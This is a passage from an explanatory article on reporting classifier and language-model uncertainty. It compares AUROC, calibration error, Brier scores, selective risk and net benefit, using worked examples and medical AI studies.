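Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to how these methods reduce overconfidence. The methods lower confidence on correct predictions as well as errors, and remove some of the information about which images are hard. With label smoothing, the confidences of correct and incorrect predictions overlapped more. Lowering the confidence of correct predictions can shrink the average gap between confidence and accuracy as much as lowering the confidence of errors does, but only lowering the confidence of errors helps to separate the two groups.

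The effect varied with the threshold. With ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, a threshold that accepted 95% of correct predictions also accepted 45% of errors after ordinary training, but only 41% after mixup. Mixup did better at this lenient threshold, so its lower AUROC must come from worse separation at stricter ones.

Zhu and colleagues also improved both ranking and calibration with two training techniques designed to find flat minima, which are weight settings where small changes do little harm to the network's predictions. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, combining the two techniques raised AUROC from 90.8% to 93.8% and reduced ECE from 4.14% to 0.50%. On CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 85.0% to 87.2%, and ECE fell from 15.7% to 3.4%.

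None of the models in these studies has an AUROC of 1. The highest AUROC in Brom's audit was 0.958, for a fine-tuned version of Laya. A high AUROC also does not reliably predict a low calibration error. In Xie and colleagues' results, GLM4 9B has an AUROC of 0.827 and an ECE of 0.016 on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion task. Qwen3 4B has almost the same AUROC on TriviaQA, 0.829, but its ECE is 0.255.

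## What to report about a model's uncertainty

A published AUROC does not reveal how many errors a model makes or whether its probabilities are right. Five results together cover both:

1. Accuracy, with the number of errors. A model with few errors gives an imprecise AUROC. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, cite early advice to have at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller group. A model that is 99% accurate makes that many errors only on 10,000 to 20,000 test examples.
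2. AUROC for detecting misclassifications, with its tie rule and a note on whether it pools several datasets. Pooling can raise or lower the figure, and ties matter a great deal when a model uses only a few confidence values.
3. A reliability diagram, and a calibration error with its number and type of bins. The diagram shows where the model is overconfident and where it is underconfident, which a single error figure cannot.
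4. A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, before and after recalibration on held-out data. The difference shows how much of the loss came only from the scale of the confidences.
5. Coverage and selective risk at the thresholds that users will apply. These show what happens when someone acts on the stated numbers.

The fourth item needs held-out data because recalibration can fit the noise in a small sample. Isotonic regression lowers the Brier score of the ten predictions used earlier from 0.186 to 0.100, but it was fitted to those same predictions, so much of that gain would probably disappear on new ones. If the recalibration can change the order of the confidence scores, as temperature scaling can with three or more classes, the evaluator should report AUROC again. Otherwise a reader may mistake the effect of a change in ranking for the effect of a change in scale.

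The right thresholds for the fifth item depend on the use. The forum post *PSA* asks researchers who build detectors of misaligned AI behaviour to report the share of cases caught at false positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, because rare events matter most there. Those figures are more useful than AUROC here but, like AUROC, they depend only on the order of the scores.

### A specimen report

Suppose two models, C and D, answer the same 1,000 questions. Each uses only three confidence values, as language models often do when asked to state their confidence.

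| Questions | Correct answers | Confidence of C | Confidence of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 490 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 300 | 240 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 120 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

The models rank their answers identically, but D is far more confident in the lower two groups. The evaluator fits the recalibration on a second set of questions, and we assume each group is as accurate on that set as on the first.

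| Result | C | D | What it justifies saying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (150 errors) | 85% | 85% | Both models get 15% of the questions wrong. |
| AUROC, ties counting ½, one dataset | 0.802 | 0.802 | Both rank their answers equally well. |
| ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 0.015 | 0.112 | D's confidences are about 11 percentage points too high on average, and C's are close to its accuracy. |
| Brier score for correctness | 0.106 | 0.132 | C's probabilities are closer to the outcomes. |
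| Brier score after recalibration | 0.106 | 0.106 | D's disadvantage came entirely from its scale. |
| Coverage at confidence 0.9 or above | 50% | 100% | A cut-off of 0.9 filters C's answers but none of D's. |
| Selective risk at that cut-off | 2% | 15% | Accepting answers at 0.9 is much riskier with D. |

With AUROC alone, a reader could justify only the second sentence. The tie rule also matters because 28,900 of the 127,500 pairs are ties. The AUROC would be 0.689 if ties counted as failures and 0.915 if they counted as successes.

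Real models can differ in the same way. *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested image classifiers that screen retinal photographs for disease, and reported ranking, calibration and selective prediction separately. Two of the classifiers use the same pretrained network, but one was trained with ordinary cross-entropy and the other with a version of focal loss meant to improve calibration. The paper's AUROC is the classification AUROC, which measures how well a model separates diseased eyes from healthy ones.

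| Disease and training loss | Classification AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration, cross-entropy | 0.911 | 0.257 | 0.156 |
| Macular degeneration, focal loss | 0.912 | 0.350 | 0.190 |
| Diabetic retinopathy, cross-entropy | 0.792 | 0.045 | 0.183 |
| Diabetic retinopathy, focal loss | 0.796 | 0.165 | 0.213 |

The two columns other than AUROC show that the focal loss made the probabilities worse for both diseases, although it was meant to improve them. Judged by AUROC alone, the focal loss looks harmless or even slightly better.

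### Scores that are not probabilities

Some confidence scores are not on a probability scale. The entropy of a ten-class softmax, for example, ranges from 0 to 2.30 with natural logarithms. A researcher who uses such a score can either report AUROC without a calibration error and claim only that the score ranks predictions, or convert the score into a probability and test its calibration.

Rescaling an uncertainty score such as entropy to the range from 0 to 1 does not make it a probability of being correct. Suppose a model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9 on two images, and is right 90% of the time at that confidence. On one image the remaining 0.1 all goes to a single class, and on the other it is spread evenly over the other nine classes. The entropies are 0.325 and 0.545. Dividing each by the maximum possible entropy and subtracting the result from 1 gives scores of 0.86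 and 0.76. An ECE that treated these scores as confidences would partly measure the arbitrary conversion.

A better method is to fit the conversion on labelled data. Gogulapati (2026) does this in *ShiftGuard* for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 set-aside images to fit a logistic regression that estimates the probability of an error from the largest softmax probability and the entropy. Gogulapati then tests these estimates with a Brier score and a 15-bin ECE, separately from their AUROC. Combining the two inputs barely improved the ranking, with an AUROC of 0.9235 compared with 0.9233 for entropy alone. The benefit of the conversion is that its output can be checked against error rates in test data.

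In Gogulapati's study, with a target error rate of 5% and 1,000 calibration images, the entropy threshold accepted 84.8% of the test images, and 2.05% of those predictions were wrong. The threshold still guarantees only the 5% target, because the 2.05% comes from one test sample. When no threshold meets the target, Gogulapati reports the error rate as undefined rather than zero, so a method cannot get a perfect score by rejecting every image.

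### What clinical guidance requires

Medical researchers have standard guidance for reporting models that predict a patient's risk. The main checklist is TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, published to replace a version from 2015. It asks researchers to:

- name every performance measure and plot they used and explain why, with discrimination, calibration and clinical utility as examples;
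- explain any thresholds and how they chose them;
- give confidence intervals, including for important subgroups;
- describe any recalibration and report the model's performance afterwards.

Collins and colleagues say that the checklist covers reporting and does not prescribe how to evaluate a model. Researchers who measured only AUROC could therefore complete the item on performance measures if they gave a reason. Under another item, researchers who correct for class imbalance should report any later recalibration. That item applies to the retinal classifiers, which were trained with extra weight on the rarer class. Such weighting tends to make the predicted probability of a rare disease higher than its true frequency, which may explain part of the large ECE for macular degeneration.

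Van Calster and colleagues review 32 performance measures and call four results essential: AUROC, a smoothed calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the condition. They prefer the calibration plot to ECE because ECE does not show whether the predicted probabilities are too high or too low. The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), recommends the same four.

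Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a study of 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, its classification AUROC was 0.91. But its probabilities were too low, and 23% more women had cancer than it predicted. Doctors often recommend more extensive surgery when the probability is at least 10%, which implies that missing a cancer is nine times as harmful as operating unnecessarily. Net benefit uses the same weighting. For $n$ patients and a threshold $t$,

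$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

At a 10% threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 women with cancer and 164 without, so its net benefit was 0.443. Giving all 894 women the more extensive surgery would have a net benefit of 0.428, and giving it to none would have 0. The model is therefore better than either alternative at this threshold, but its advantage over giving all the women this surgery is smaller than an AUROC of 0.91 might suggest. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, but no woman would reach the threshold and the net benefit would fall to 0.

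Recalibrating ADNEX improved its Brier score but worsened its classification accuracy at the 10% threshold, probably because raising the probabilities moved more women above 10%. This catches more cancers but leads to more unnecessary operations. Accuracy counts these two kinds of error equally, although a 10% threshold implies that missing a cancer is worse than operating unnecessarily. An evaluator who judged the recalibration by accuracy would have rejected it, even though it improved the probabilities.

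### How often studies leave calibration out

Despite the guidance, many medical AI studies do not assess calibration. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) found that only 12 of 169 studies (7%) did so, even counting the Brier score as a calibration assessment. *Before Sepsis Strikes* (Alghoul, Alabid and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of models that predict complications after abdominal surgery. Of these, 9 (20%) explicitly analyzed calibration, and only 7 reported net benefit or a decision curve.

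Only 4 of the 24 studies in *Characterization of Models for Identifying Physical and Cognitive Frailty in Older Adults*, a review of models for people with diabetes, left calibration out. Most of those models used logistic regression, so statisticians may report calibration more often than machine-learning researchers do. However, *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* cites systematic reviews in which calibration was assessed far less often than discrimination for both statistical and machine-learning models. These counts all come from medicine and do not show how often papers on misclassification detection omit calibration.

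### Putting confidence back into one number

Reporting five results makes models harder to compare, so a single figure for both ranking and calibration would be convenient. In May 2026, Martin-Maroto and colleagues proposed several measures, including a confidence-weighted AUC (cwAUC) and the Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR).

The cwAUC is a weighted version of the classification AUROC for one class against the rest. Each pair of an example in the class and an example outside it keeps its usual score $s_{ij}$, but its weight is the product of the model's confidences $c_i$ and $c_j$ in the two predictions:

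$$\text{cwAUC} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j\, s_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j}$$

Martin-Maroto and colleagues argue that cwAUC captures information about calibration that AUROC cannot. It does depend on the size of the confidences, but it is a poor test of calibration. If the ranking is perfect, every $s_{ij}$ is 1 and so is cwAUC, whatever the confidences are. Multiplying all the confidences by the same constant also leaves cwAUC unchanged, because the constant cancels.

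Applying the same weighting to misclassification detection, with correct and incorrect predictions as the two groups, gives Model C a score of 0.811 and Model D a score of 0.805. These scores are very close, although the models' ECEs are 0.015 and 0.112. Halving all of C's confidences would raise its ECE to 0.42, but its score would stay at 0.811, still above D's. Martin-Maroto and colleagues say that cwAUC does not capture the risk of overconfidence, so they pair their weighted measures with CSR.

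CSR looks only at the errors. For $N$ predictions with confidences $c_i$ below 1,

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\text{wrong}} \frac{1}{1-c_i}$$

A calibrated model makes one error in every 1,000 predictions at a confidence of 0.999, so an error at that confidence counts as 1,000 predictions, and an error at 0.5 counts as 2. For a calibrated model, these counts add up to about $N$, so CSR is about 1. A CSR of 10 means that a calibrated model would need ten times as many predictions to produce the same errors.

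This makes CSR good at detecting confident errors. Model C has a CSR of 0.88, within one standard deviation of 1, while Model D has a CSR of 3.1, almost nine standard deviations above 1. The overconfident model from earlier, whose errors all have a confidence of 0.99, has a CSR of 10 although its ECE is only 0.098.

But a CSR of 1 does not prove that a model is calibrated. Model B from the investment example is wrong 60% of the time, always with a confidence of 0.4, so its CSR is 0.6/0.6 = 1, but its ECE is 0.40. Its overconfidence at 0.4 offsets its underconfidence at 0.6. Opposite errors can also cancel within an ECE bin, but in CSR they can cancel across the whole confidence range. CSR can also miss confident errors if they are rare. If the overconfident model were right 99% of the time instead of 90%, its CSR would be exactly 1.

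CSR can also depend heavily on a few predictions. Martin-Maroto and colleagues tested it on 15 datasets with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The average CSR was 1.12 for the original confidences, 0.90 after Platt scaling and 326,167 after isotonic regression. Isotonic regression can assign a confidence of exactly 1, and an error at that confidence would make CSR infinite, so an analyst has to cap the confidences, and the cap can determine the size of the result. CSR still gave a useful warning after isotonic regression, when it was more than three standard deviations above 1 on 10 of the 15 datasets, compared with 2 before recalibration and none after Platt scaling.

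Martin-Maroto and colleagues also convert CSR into a "risk probability", which they describe as the probability that the confidences are risky. It is actually one minus a p-value, so it measures how unusual such a high CSR would be for a calibrated model. A calibrated model will sometimes get a high risk probability by chance.

A proper scoring rule is better when a researcher needs one number, for example to choose between models on the same dataset. Unlike cwAUC and CSR, it gives the best expected score to the correct probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues recommend such measures for comparing models but consider separate results more informative because they show how a model could be improved. An older essay, *In Machine Learning Predictions for Health Care the Confusion Matrix* (2018), argues more broadly for using several measures because no single measure is simple, intuitive, correct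 and foolproof.

The separate results are worth reporting. The Brier scores of C and D, 0.106 and 0.132, are enough to choose C, but a reader needs the recalibrated scores to see that D doesn't have to be retrained. CSR is a useful addition when confident errors are especially harmful, as long as the evaluator also publishes the reliability diagram.
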